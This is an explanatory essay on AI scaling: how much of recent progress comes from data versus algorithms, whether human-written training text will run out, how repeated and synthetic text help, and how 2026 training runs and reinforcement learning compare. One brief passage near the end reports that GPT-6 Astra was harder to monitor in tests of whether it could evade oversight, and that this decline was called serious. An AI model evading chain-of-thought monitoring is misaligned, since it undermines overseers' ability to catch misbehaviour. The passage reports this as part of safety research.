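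The numbers are invented, and the conclusion holds only if the model learns patterns in order of strength and the number it learns grows in proportion to the resources. The ability must also depend only on patterns that the curators have moved up. If advanced mathematics builds on other skills that stay at rank 500,000, the resources needed fall by at most a factor of two. The added text also has to contain the real patterns in enough variety, so a million versions of the same exercise would not be enough.

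"Resources" is also ambiguous. If the number of patterns a model learns is proportional to its size, the model needs a tenth as many parameters. Training time also falls. With s = 0.3, a pattern at rank 100,000 is 20 times as strong as one at rank one million, so in Millidge's first account it takes a twentieth as much training to learn. If the original model was only just large enough and trained for only just long enough, compute would fall by a factor of 200. Millidge's factor of ten covers parameters and data together, so it is conservative under these assumptions.

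Reordering the patterns need not change how quickly their strength falls with rank. The loss on the curated text could therefore follow the same curve as before, while the model became good at mathematics at a much earlier point on that curve. Other patterns move down the list to make room, and the model will learn those later or never.

### Better algorithms or better data?

Researchers often measure progress by how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one, and they credit the reduction to better algorithms. In the mathematics example, the whole reduction would count as algorithmic progress even if nobody had changed the algorithm. Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that this happens routinely. Alibaba's Qwen3, he says, has almost the same architecture and training method as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better, mainly because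 its training text is larger and much closer to the tasks people test. He suspects that Llama 2 is still better on obscure forum posts from 2008. To test his argument, he proposed training old and new designs on both old and new data.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website published such an experiment in September 2026. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested combinations of model designs from 2019 to 2025 and public datasets from the same years, using up to 10^19 operations per training run. Because the training texts differed, the experiment compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by their losses. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs by a factor of 3.7.

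Better designs and better data together gave a measured improvement of 1.57 times per year, or about 15 times over six years, well below the factor of 44 that one might expect from the two combined. Much of the gain from better designs therefore disappeared when the data were also better. "Better" here means better for these benchmarks. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than an older set of ordinary web pages, probably because the tests reward everyday English. The advantage of newer data may shrink in large models, as the results on unfiltered text suggest, whereas some newer designs matter mainly because they keep very large training runs stable.

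Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attribute more of the progress to algorithms. They started from an estimate that models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and could account for a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that factor came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and from Hoffmann's recipe for dividing compute between size and data. Both changes improve efficiency more at larger scales. In their experiments, transformers had a better exponent than LSTMs, whereas Kaplan's team had found mainly a constant difference. They estimated that better data contributed a factor of three at most, but left it out of the total because the estimate was so uncertain.

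The two results conflict less than they seem to. The crossed experiment's 2019 starting point was already a transformer, so it left out the switch to transformers, the biggest change in Gundlach's account. Gundlach and colleagues also compared losses on the same kind of text, so they could not measure a gain from better text. Their result is also uncertain because their largest LSTM had only about 20 million parameters, and they extrapolated its curve to 10^23 operations.

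Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that better data and scale-dependent algorithms both matter. Its best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, though anything from twofold to fiftyfold is plausible. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and the differences in their design seem far too small to explain that. But some estimates that try to exclude synthetic text and models trained on the output of other models still show very fast progress, so Epoch AI doubts that better data explain everything.

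Each generation of GPT models had better data as well as more compute, but people usually credited the improvement to scale. Millidge thinks that a model of GPT-4's size trained on text like GPT-3's, even on as many tokens as GPT-4, would have done substantially worse on every benchmark. OpenAI never released such a model, so we can't tell from the public record how much of the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came from scale alone.

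## Will training text run out, and what does the law predict then?

Better text makes a training run more useful, but the Chinchilla formula also requires more text as compute grows, and the supply of human-written text is limited. At a machine-learning conference in December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and predicted that pretraining in its familiar form would end, because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet.

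Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed forecasts of AI training compute, agrees that text may run short but denies that this would refute the scaling laws, because a shortage of chips or text doesn't change how loss depends on compute. He accepts that the laws would fail in a looser sense if developers could no longer use them to make better models. In that sense, he thinks a shortage of text may already be a problem for training runs at 2026 levels of compute, and probably a serious one at the levels of 2028 to 2030. But this is a forecast, so he considers it false to say that the laws "have ended".

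He isn't certain of the forecast either. Most published research on how much a model can learn from a given text was done when researchers assumed text was unlimited, and companies may find better methods now that they have a reason to look. His argument defends the law well, but it is less reassuring for anyone who has paid for data centers on the assumption that developers can keep following it.

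### How much text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) made the best-known estimate of the data stock, the human-written text that developers could use for training, in *Will we run out of data?* They first put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it all by 2024. In a revision published by Epoch AI in June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues raised the figure to about 300 trillion, with a 90 percent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

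The new estimate starts with Google's search index, which probably holds about 250 billion pages, though anything from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion is plausible. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. These figures give roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, Villalobos and colleagues get a median of 510 trillion.

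Much of this text is junk. Based on filtering experiments, they think developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of it without hurting a model's performance much, which leaves about 50 to 200 trillion tokens. They then multiply by three to five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. The 300 trillion tokens therefore include perhaps 100 trillion tokens of actual text, and the rest is repetition, so a developer can't extend the total by repeating the text.

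The estimate grew thirtyfold in two years, which is reason for some suspicion. Most of the increase came from changes in what counts as useful text. The first version assumed that about half of the good text had to come from books, papers and similar sources, but later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better. The estimate could rise again if Mohri and colleagues are right that very large models learn even from unfiltered pages. It would fall if repeating text works less well at large scale than in small experiments.

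The date of exhaustion also depends on how fast training sets grow. They had been growing about 2.4 times a year, and Villalobos and colleagues put the median year in which a single training run would use the whole stock at 2028, with an 80 percent range of 2026 to 2032. Published training sets have kept up with this pace:

| Model | Year | Training tokens | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
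| Gopher | 2021 | 0.3 trillion | 0.1% |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | about 15.6 trillion | 5% |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion | 12% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | about 40 trillion | 13% |

A developer that started from Scout's 40 trillion tokens in April 2025 and increased its training data 2.4 times a year would reach 300 trillion in the summer of 2027. The totals count every token a model reads, including any repeats, and Scout's total includes images and video, so they overstate how much text is already in use. But the companies with the largest budgets mostly keep their figures secret. Nesov estimates that even gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in August 2025, needed 100 to 200 trillion tokens.

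### How large a training run can the stock support?

Suppose a developer trains on D tokens and uses t tokens for each parameter. The model then has D/t parameters, and the approximation C = 6ND becomes

C = 6D²/t

A model trained on 300 trillion tokens, at the usual 20 tokens per parameter, would have 15 trillion parameters and take 2.7 × 10^28 operations to train. That is about 60 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 3. At this ratio, compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, so the tenfold uncertainty in the stock of text becomes a hundredfold uncertainty in compute, from 3 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^29 operations.

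Nesov thinks 20 tokens per parameter is too low for current models. Meta found about 40 to be best for Llama 3.1 405B. A January 2025 study of mixtures of experts found that a model using one in eight of its parameters for each token needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as one using all of them. Multiplying 40 by three gives 120 tokens per active parameter, and the stock of text then supports only 4.5 × 10^27 operations. For models that use one parameter in 32, Nesov's ratio is 240, and the limit drops to about 2.3 × 10^27.

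Villalobos and colleagues reach a similar range by a different method. They put the limit at about 5 × 10^28 operations, because they expect the stock of text to be nearer 400 trillion tokens when developers exhaust it. If developers train smaller models on five times the usual tokens per parameter to make them cheaper to run, the limit falls to about 6 × 10^27 operations and the text runs out a year earlier.

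The next table shows how many tokens some current and planned runs would need.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed at 20 per parameter | Tokens needed at 120 per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (2025), Epoch AI's estimate | 4.6 × 10^26 | 39 trillion | 96 trillion |
| Largest data center of 2026, Nesov's estimate | 4 × 10^27 | 115 trillion | 283 trillion |
| A $140 billion training system | 5 × 10^28 | 408 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
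| A thousand times Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^29 | 1,240 trillion | 3,030 trillion |

Nesov first thought a $140 billion system might be ready in 2028, but later changed the estimate to between 2029 and 2031. The last row corresponds to the projection in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) that the largest models of 2030 will use a thousand times the compute of the largest models at the time of publication.

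At 20 tokens per parameter, the text lasts until nearly the end of the decade, but at 120, a run on the largest system of 2026 would already use almost all of it. Nesov estimates a smaller supply than Epoch does. He assumes that a model can be trained five times on the 36 to 40 trillion tokens that Alibaba and Meta reported, which gives at most 200 trillion, already short of the 283 trillion in the table.

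A shortage of text would not stop progress immediately, because developers could train larger models on the text they have. For a run of 5 × 10^28 operations, the usual ratio gives 20 trillion parameters and 408 trillion tokens. With only 300 trillion tokens, the same compute could train a model with 28 trillion parameters. The predicted loss would rise from 1.735 to 1.737 with Hoffmann's constants and would hardly change with the refitted ones. But the larger model would cost more to run, so the shortage would first raise the price of using it.

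### The plateau

If the text stops growing while compute continues to grow, the developer has to keep enlarging the model, and the loss levels off at

E + B/D^b

This plateau is the same limit as in the earlier example with Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens. Every run could match the formula's prediction exactly while the gains from one run to the next shrank, until further spending achieved almost nothing.

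The plateau can be calculated with Hoffmann's constants and with the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, treating the stock as though every token in it were fresh:

| Tokens available | Plateau, Hoffmann's constants | Plateau, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 40 trillion (Llama 4 Scout) | 1.754 | 1.839 |
| 100 trillion | 1.739 | 1.833 |
| 300 trillion | 1.726 | 1.828 |
| 1,000 trillion | 1.716 | 1.824 |

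The choice of constants changes the predicted loss by about 0.10, whereas moving across Epoch's whole range for the stock of text changes it by only 0.02 or 0.01. Most of the difference between the columns comes from E, the irreducible loss, which more text can't change. A developer cares more about how much improvement is left when the text runs out. A model with 15 trillion parameters trained on all 300 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.740 with one set of constants and 1.840 with the other. Enlarging the model without limit would lower either figure by only about 0.013.

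Estimates of this last improvement differ between the two fits. A developer who still had fresh text could match the plateau with about 8 or 9 times the compute using Hoffmann's constants, or about 80 times using the refit. Villalobos and colleagues estimate about 100 times. Developers who must train larger models on a fixed body of text therefore gain the equivalent of one or two more tenfold increases in compute, depending on which constants are used. Those constants came from models with at most about 16 billion parameters.

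The formula is also at its weakest here, because it adds the effects of model size and data separately, which implies that a lack of text hurts small and large models equally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million tokens and letting each model read the text many times. Having less text hurt larger models more, and a formula in which size and data interact fitted the results much better. If the same is true at larger scale, enlarging a model on a fixed body of text would help even less than the plateau calculation suggests.

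The calculation also assumes that new text resembles the old. Developers have presumably used much of the best text already, so the last 100 trillion tokens may be less useful for training than the first 100 trillion were.

### Can a model read the same text again?

The simplest remedy for a shortage is repetition. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that a few passes over the same text do little harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. To describe such results, they replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

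D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times as much as one, sixteen are worth 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16 times as much. Villalobos and colleagues based their adjustment for repetition on this work, but capped it at five because more passes would waste so much compute.

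In this formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful. In practice it does become harmful, because a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff's team saw this happen but left most of the badly overfitted runs out of its fit. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead count repeated tokens as fresh and add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is

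P·R·N/U

where P is a constant. It grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of unique text grows.

With 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10^19 operations, Muennighoff's formula gives a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes over the data, while Lovelace's gives one with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three. Lovelace and colleagues trained both. The larger model reached a loss of 2.88 and the smaller one 2.96, so the newer formula was clearly better at this scale.

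Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly, by checking how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. As the passes continued, the average value of a repeated token fell to a half after a critical number of passes, roughly

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

Here D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats. The critical number is about 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10 passes at 240. Nesov had suggested that a run of 5 × 10^28 operations might make 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens, at 240 tokens per active parameter. He doubted that this would work well, and Chai and Xiong's formula puts it past the point where a repeat keeps half its value.

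Chai and Xiong predict that when the amount of text is fixed, adding compute eventually raises the loss. For 500 million unique tokens, their fit predicts the lowest loss with 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes through the text. Larger models and longer runs do worse, at least within the range they studied. In separate runs on a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. That number barely changed when the text grew in proportion to the model, so the problem is worst for developers who enlarge their models without adding text.

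Repeating one block of text several times before moving on to the next gave a higher loss than spreading the repeats across the whole training run. Text that was easier to predict lost its value sooner when repeated.

These penalties depend only on the number of passes and the ratio of parameters to text. If a developer keeps both fixed, the penalty stays the same as the run grows, while the benefit of extra text shrinks. For example, if a model with 28 trillion parameters read 100 trillion tokens four times, repetition would add about 0.05 to its loss by Chai and Xiong's formula. By the Chinchilla formula, reading 400 trillion tokens of fresh text instead of 100 trillion would lower the loss by only 0.006 to 0.016. Taken literally, the formulas imply that the three extra passes would raise the model's loss.

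This extends a fit to models nearly 80,000 times larger than the largest in Chai and Xiong's main experiment, so the penalty may well behave differently at that scale. But Epoch's estimate of 300 trillion tokens depends on repetition working in the largest runs, and the public experiments are far too small to show that. Without repetition, the stock is closer to 100 trillion tokens, which would support about a ninth of the compute at 20 tokens per parameter.

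### Learning more from each token

Some of the harm comes from the training recipe and can be avoided. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times its usual value cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) took this approach further by training on only 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. With the standard recipe, too many passes over the text or too many parameters made the loss rise, and the lowest loss they reached was 3.75. When they tuned weight decay separately for each model size, the loss kept falling as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. The standard recipe would need 5.17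 times as much text to match that.

Models trained on the same 200 million tokens therefore plateaued at three different levels, depending on how the team trained them. This is evidence against the claim that the text alone determines where progress stops. It also gives some support to Nesov's caution, because the gains came from fairly simple changes that researchers had little reason to try while text was plentiful.

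The better recipes, however, seem to multiply the value of the text by a constant factor without changing how fast the loss falls as the text grows. Kim and colleagues fitted a scaling law to each recipe using between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the exponents for data were nearly the same, at 0.23 to 0.24. If training sets grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, a 5.17-fold gain covers less than two years of growth.

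The method also needs an enormous amount of compute. The best group of models that the team actually trained did as well as 3.75 times as much text would have allowed without the method. Its five models had 1.4 billion parameters each, which together came to 35 parameters for every token of text, whereas Chinchilla had one parameter for every 20 tokens. At the same ratio, 100 trillion tokens would call for 3,500 trillion parameters. Developers with trillions of tokens have far too little compute for that, so they could get only part of this gain. The method suits smaller collections better. In one test, eight models trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text scored higher on average than a single model trained on 73 billion.

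Xu and colleagues tried a method that needs less compute. They trained models on ordinary text and on copies with some of the earlier tokens hidden, which makes it harder to predict the next token from memorised passages. Even with well-tuned weight decay, this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. They also tested diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. Other researchers had reported that these learn more from repeated text than ordinary models do. Xu and colleagues found the same with the usual weight decay, where the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With stronger weight decay, the ordinary model reached 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48, so most of the reported advantage came from poorly tuned ordinary models.

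### Text written by models

Models can produce as much text as anyone could want. By 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year, which is close to the size of the largest published training sets. But it is hard to get a model to learn something new from such text.

If developers train each generation of models on text from the previous one, the text can become more uniform and less realistic, a problem called model collapse. This happens because rare things disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every million documents, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million new ones. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, a second model trained only on those documents cannot learn it, and neither can any later model in the chain. With many rare facts, the text loses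 much of its variety over several generations.

Training on model-written text is a particular problem if Millidge is right that larger models lower the loss by learning ever weaker patterns. A model's output contains the patterns it has already learned, but the ones a larger model would need to learn next are missing or unreliable. If a model has learned k patterns and a new model trains only on its output, the new model's reducible loss can't fall much below the k^−s that the first model had left, however many tokens it trains on.

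Mixing real and synthetic text works better. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on their 200 million real tokens and used it to generate new text. They then trained a fresh model of the same size on both. It beat the first model and reached a loss of about 3.43, their estimate for an infinitely large single model. In another test, eight such models together had a loss of 3.32. A single model, the same size as one of the eight, reached 3.36 when trained on the real text and text the eight had generated, compared with 3.57 for the best model trained on the real text alone.

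A likely explanation for this is that separately trained models pick up different features of the same text, so a model that learns from another's output combines what both would have found. Synthetic text would then help a model get more out of the existing stock of text, but only up to the limit of what that stock contains, because a model's output can't contain more information about the world than the model took from its training text. Rewriting web pages, which Ardalani's team found most useful when mixed with ordinary pages, may work in a similar way.

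Developers can add information to synthetic data by checking a model's output. In mathematics, programming and games, a computer can often tell whether an answer is right, and keeping only the right ones gives the next model information that the first didn't have. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solves geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic examples. Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data one of the most promising remedies for a shortage of text, but in 2024 they found reliable gains only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and code. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had already generated a lot of synthetic data, but that it would be "very strange" if the best way to train a model were just to generate a quadrillion tokens (Fortune, 2024).

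### Images, video and private text

Developers can also train on other kinds of human data, such as images and video. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web holds 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, if one image or one second of video counts as 30 tokens. Adding these to the 300 trillion tokens of text would multiply the supply by 6.5, which is only a little over two years' growth at 2.4 times a year. The 30-token figure is a counting convention and doesn't measure how much a second of video helps a model predict text. Some experiments have found that training on several kinds of data together helps with each, but Villalobos and colleagues concluded that images and video alone would not prevent a shortage.

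Computer code is closer to ordinary text, and there is better evidence that it helps. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python code could double the effective amount of training data, even when they tested the models only on ordinary language. However, much public code is already in training sets.

Training on text from social networks and messaging services as well as the web would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. Epoch estimates that these two sources each hold about a quadrillion tokens. But people wrote most of this text without expecting a company to train a model on it, so using it would violate their privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. The text is also lower in quality and split among competing companies. Meta has started with public posts, which are easier to use, and trained Llama 4 partly on those from Facebook and Instagram.

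Paying people to write more general text would be far too expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. It could still be worth paying for small amounts of expert writing in fields where models are weak.

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI acknowledges that finding enough data for the largest runs may be hard, but expects synthetic data and other media to make the problem "surmountable". At 20 tokens per parameter, a run a thousand times the size of Grok 3 would need about 1,240 trillion tokens. The text, images and video together come to 1,950 trillion, which is nominally enough, but more than two thirds of that is video.

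## Did scaling up resume after 2025, and what came of it?

In 2025 developers ran short of chips before they ran short of text, and forecasts differed on what would happen once new data centers opened. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to train GPT-6 with more compute than GPT-4.5, partly because OpenAI was about to receive many more chips. Josh You told the publication Transformer that he did not expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 operations until 2027. Toby Ord was more pessimistic, arguing in October 2025 that growth in pretraining had stalled and that reinforcement learning scaled too poorly to replace it, so extra computing power would bring less progress than people expected.

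### The large runs of 2026

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, three months after GPT-5. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, wrote that better pretraining had produced a drastic jump and that he saw "no walls in sight". He also credited better post-training. Google did not publish the model's training compute or loss. Vinyals's statement is evidence that Google could still improve pretraining, but we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from a larger training run rather than better text or a better model design.

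OpenAI took longer. Vladimir Nesov thinks that OpenAI probably built o3 and then GPT-5.1 by further training the pretrained model behind GPT-4o, from 2024. If so, much of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 owed little to new pretraining. That changed with GPT-5.5, released on 23 April 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "a new pre-train" and said that about two years of research had gone into it (Thompson, 2026, *GPT 6*).

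Nesov estimates that Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, took about 1.3 × 10^27 operations to pretrain, and that GPT-5.5 may have taken as many. The estimate is based on the chips that a leading developer could have devoted to one run in late 2025. These would draw about 300 megawatts and could perform roughly 4 × 10^20 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, they would reach 1.3 × 10^27 operations in three months. Nesov guesses that a model of this kind has about 10 trillion parameters and uses 1.3 trillion of them for each token. By the approximation C = 6ND, it would have been trained on about 167 trillion tokens, including any repeats.

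GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI called it the company's largest training run so far and said the run used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. If "largest" refers to compute, Epoch AI's forecast about GPT-6 was right.

OpenAI did not give the number of operations, but the chip count allows a rough estimate. The site's Nvidia GB200 chips can each perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. At 40 percent of full speed, 100,000 of them would perform between 0.8 × 10^27 and 1.6 × 10^27 operations in three months. Thompson's approximate dates suggest that pretraining lasted closer to six months, which would double both figures if all the chips ran throughout.

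| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.6 to 2.5 × 10^26 | Benchmark scores, or OpenAI's version numbers |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, speculative |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | perhaps 1.3 × 10^27 | Nesov, from available hardware |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2026 | about 1.3 × 10^27 | Nesov, from available hardware |
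| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^27 per three months | Number of chips |

None of the 2026 figures comes from a developer, and they could easily be off by a factor of two or three. Epoch AI's estimate for Opus 4 implies a ninefold increase from that model to Anthropic's Mythos 5, but Nesov thinks the increase was probably no more than fourfold. Still, the 2026 runs were clearly larger than the 2025 runs, and You's date of 2027 was probably too late.

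Developers also seem to be planning further increases. PC Gamer reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spoke of plans to bring four times as much hardware online. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending in November 2026 at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

### Why large models became affordable

The best argument for Howard's side in 2025 was that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 instead of giving it reasoning training. Hardware memory partly explains that decision. To produce each token, chips must read the model's parameters from memory, and this works best when the whole model fits inside one group of closely connected chips. A common server of early 2025 connected eight chips with 1.5 terabytes of memory in total. The GB200 racks that followed connect 72 chips with 13.7 terabytes.

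Nesov thinks GPT-4.5 may have had around 7 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill almost five of the older servers but fit in a single new rack, with room left for the text the model is processing. The new hardware also matters for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate enormous numbers of attempts during training, so a model that runs slowly also trains slowly.

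Prices fell accordingly. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, whereas Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a maximum of $50 for Astra. An hour of continuous output costs about $6 at the 33 tokens a second its testers observed. The price per token understates the cost of an answer from a reasoning model, which may write thousands of tokens first. But customers in 2026 were paying for models probably trained with several times GPT-4.5's compute, so the claim that further scaling costs too much did not hold for long.

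### What the new models could do

OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score was about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025. Epoch AI has since revised the problems, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Astra also scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games, and an internal version solved ten open mathematics problems before the release.

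These improvements are much larger than the ones that disappointed people in 2025. Their cause is harder to identify because OpenAI credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together and has not released a version of Astra without the later stages for comparison.

Some of the results clearly depend on inference compute. In one demonstration that Thompson describes, 16 copies of Astra divided up a research problem, worked separately and assembled a proof. But not all of the gains come from working longer. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. The times come from simulations and partly reflect how fast each model runs. Latent.Space also reports that Astra needs fewer tokens than Sol for its results, which suggests that the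 model itself is better.

A reasoning model can improve by writing a longer chain of thought, the working it writes before its answer. The effect of pretraining is easier to see when the model has to answer immediately, because it can then use only the calculation inside the network. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that the ability to reason without written working closely tracks improvements in pretraining. So pretraining was still adding something that longer chains of thought do not supply.

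That is better evidence against the end of scaling than a high benchmark score, because it rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. But it does not isolate the effect of size, because better text and a better architecture also improve pretraining. In the crossed experiment on designs and datasets, newer data produced a larger gain than newer designs. Astra's architecture also changed. Latent.Space calls it "lightly looped", which means that the network passes its internal numbers through some layers more than once. This adds calculation per token without adding parameters, which could itself help Astra reason silently.

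The same ability can make a model harder to monitor. Developers read a model's chain of thought to catch misbehavior, and *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI study, found that longer chains are usually easier to monitor. According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious.

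Despite their high scores, these models also fell short of employees. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its staff.

### Learning without a fixed text

In pretraining, the model learns from existing text, and every token provides feedback on how well the model predicted it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data by attempting tasks. Training makes successful attempts more likely, so the data change as the model improves.

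Reinforcement learning provides much less information per operation than pretraining. Suppose an attempt takes 10,000 tokens and the only feedback is whether the answer was right. The result carries one bit of information if the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits on average if it succeeds one time in a hundred, because failure was almost certain anyway. In pretraining, a loss of 1.94 corresponds to 2.8 bits per token, or 28,000 bits over the same length. Ord likewise estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

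The comparison exaggerates reinforcement learning's disadvantage. Many of the bits in ordinary text concern names and phrasing that help with nothing else, while the one bit from a solved problem concerns the ability the developer wants. Reinforcement learning can also find solutions that nobody has written down, which imitating existing text cannot do directly.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns little from tasks it always solves or never solves. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts have a 0.1 percent chance of producing even one success. If better pretraining raises the success rate to one in a thousand, that chance rises to 63 percent. A gain that appears during reinforcement learning may therefore depend on earlier pretraining, so dividing the credit between the two can be misleading.

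### Ord's calculation

Ord started from two graphs that OpenAI published in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic axis. Increasing inference compute a hundredfold raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so going from 20 to 80 percent would take four tenfold increases in compute instead of two, or 10,000 times as much.

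A later graph for o3 showed a similar result, with four tenfold increases raising the score from 26 to 88 percent. Ord found the same relation between successive models. He assumed that o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3.

He then converted this into the familiar steps between GPT models, each of which took about a hundred times the pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching such a step with inference alone takes about a thousand times the inference compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold steps as inference, the equivalent is

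1,000² = 1,000,000 times the reinforcement learning

Ord calls this "breathtakingly inefficient", but he also explains why it was a good deal at first. Suppose pretraining costs $1 billion and reinforcement learning starts at 1 percent of that:

| Spending on reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1.01 billion | – |
| $100 million | $1.1 billion | 9% |
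| $1 billion | $2 billion | 82% |
| $10 billion | $11 billion | 450% |
| $100 billion | $101 billion | 818% |

Each row brings the same benefit, roughly equal to letting the model write three times as many tokens. Going from $10 million to $100 million is a bargain for a company that would otherwise have to triple its spending on every answer, but going from $1 billion to $10 billion is much harder to justify. A chart xAI showed at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggests that the company had already reached the middle row, with about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord thought the other companies were probably close behind. He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold step, after which developers would have to rely mainly on longer inference, which customers pay for every time they use a model.

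### How well has the calculation held up?

The arithmetic is correct, but the factor of a million is uncertain because it comes from multiplying rough conversions, and most of the data concern mathematics tests at one company. If a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning were equivalent to a fivefold increase in inference compute instead of a threefold one, the factor would fall to about 20,000.

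A straight line on these graphs also cannot continue for ever, because no score exceeds 100 percent. Ord recognised that OpenAI's lines were probably the middle of an S-shaped curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured such curves directly in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

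R is the success rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The team correctly predicted the rest of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early part.

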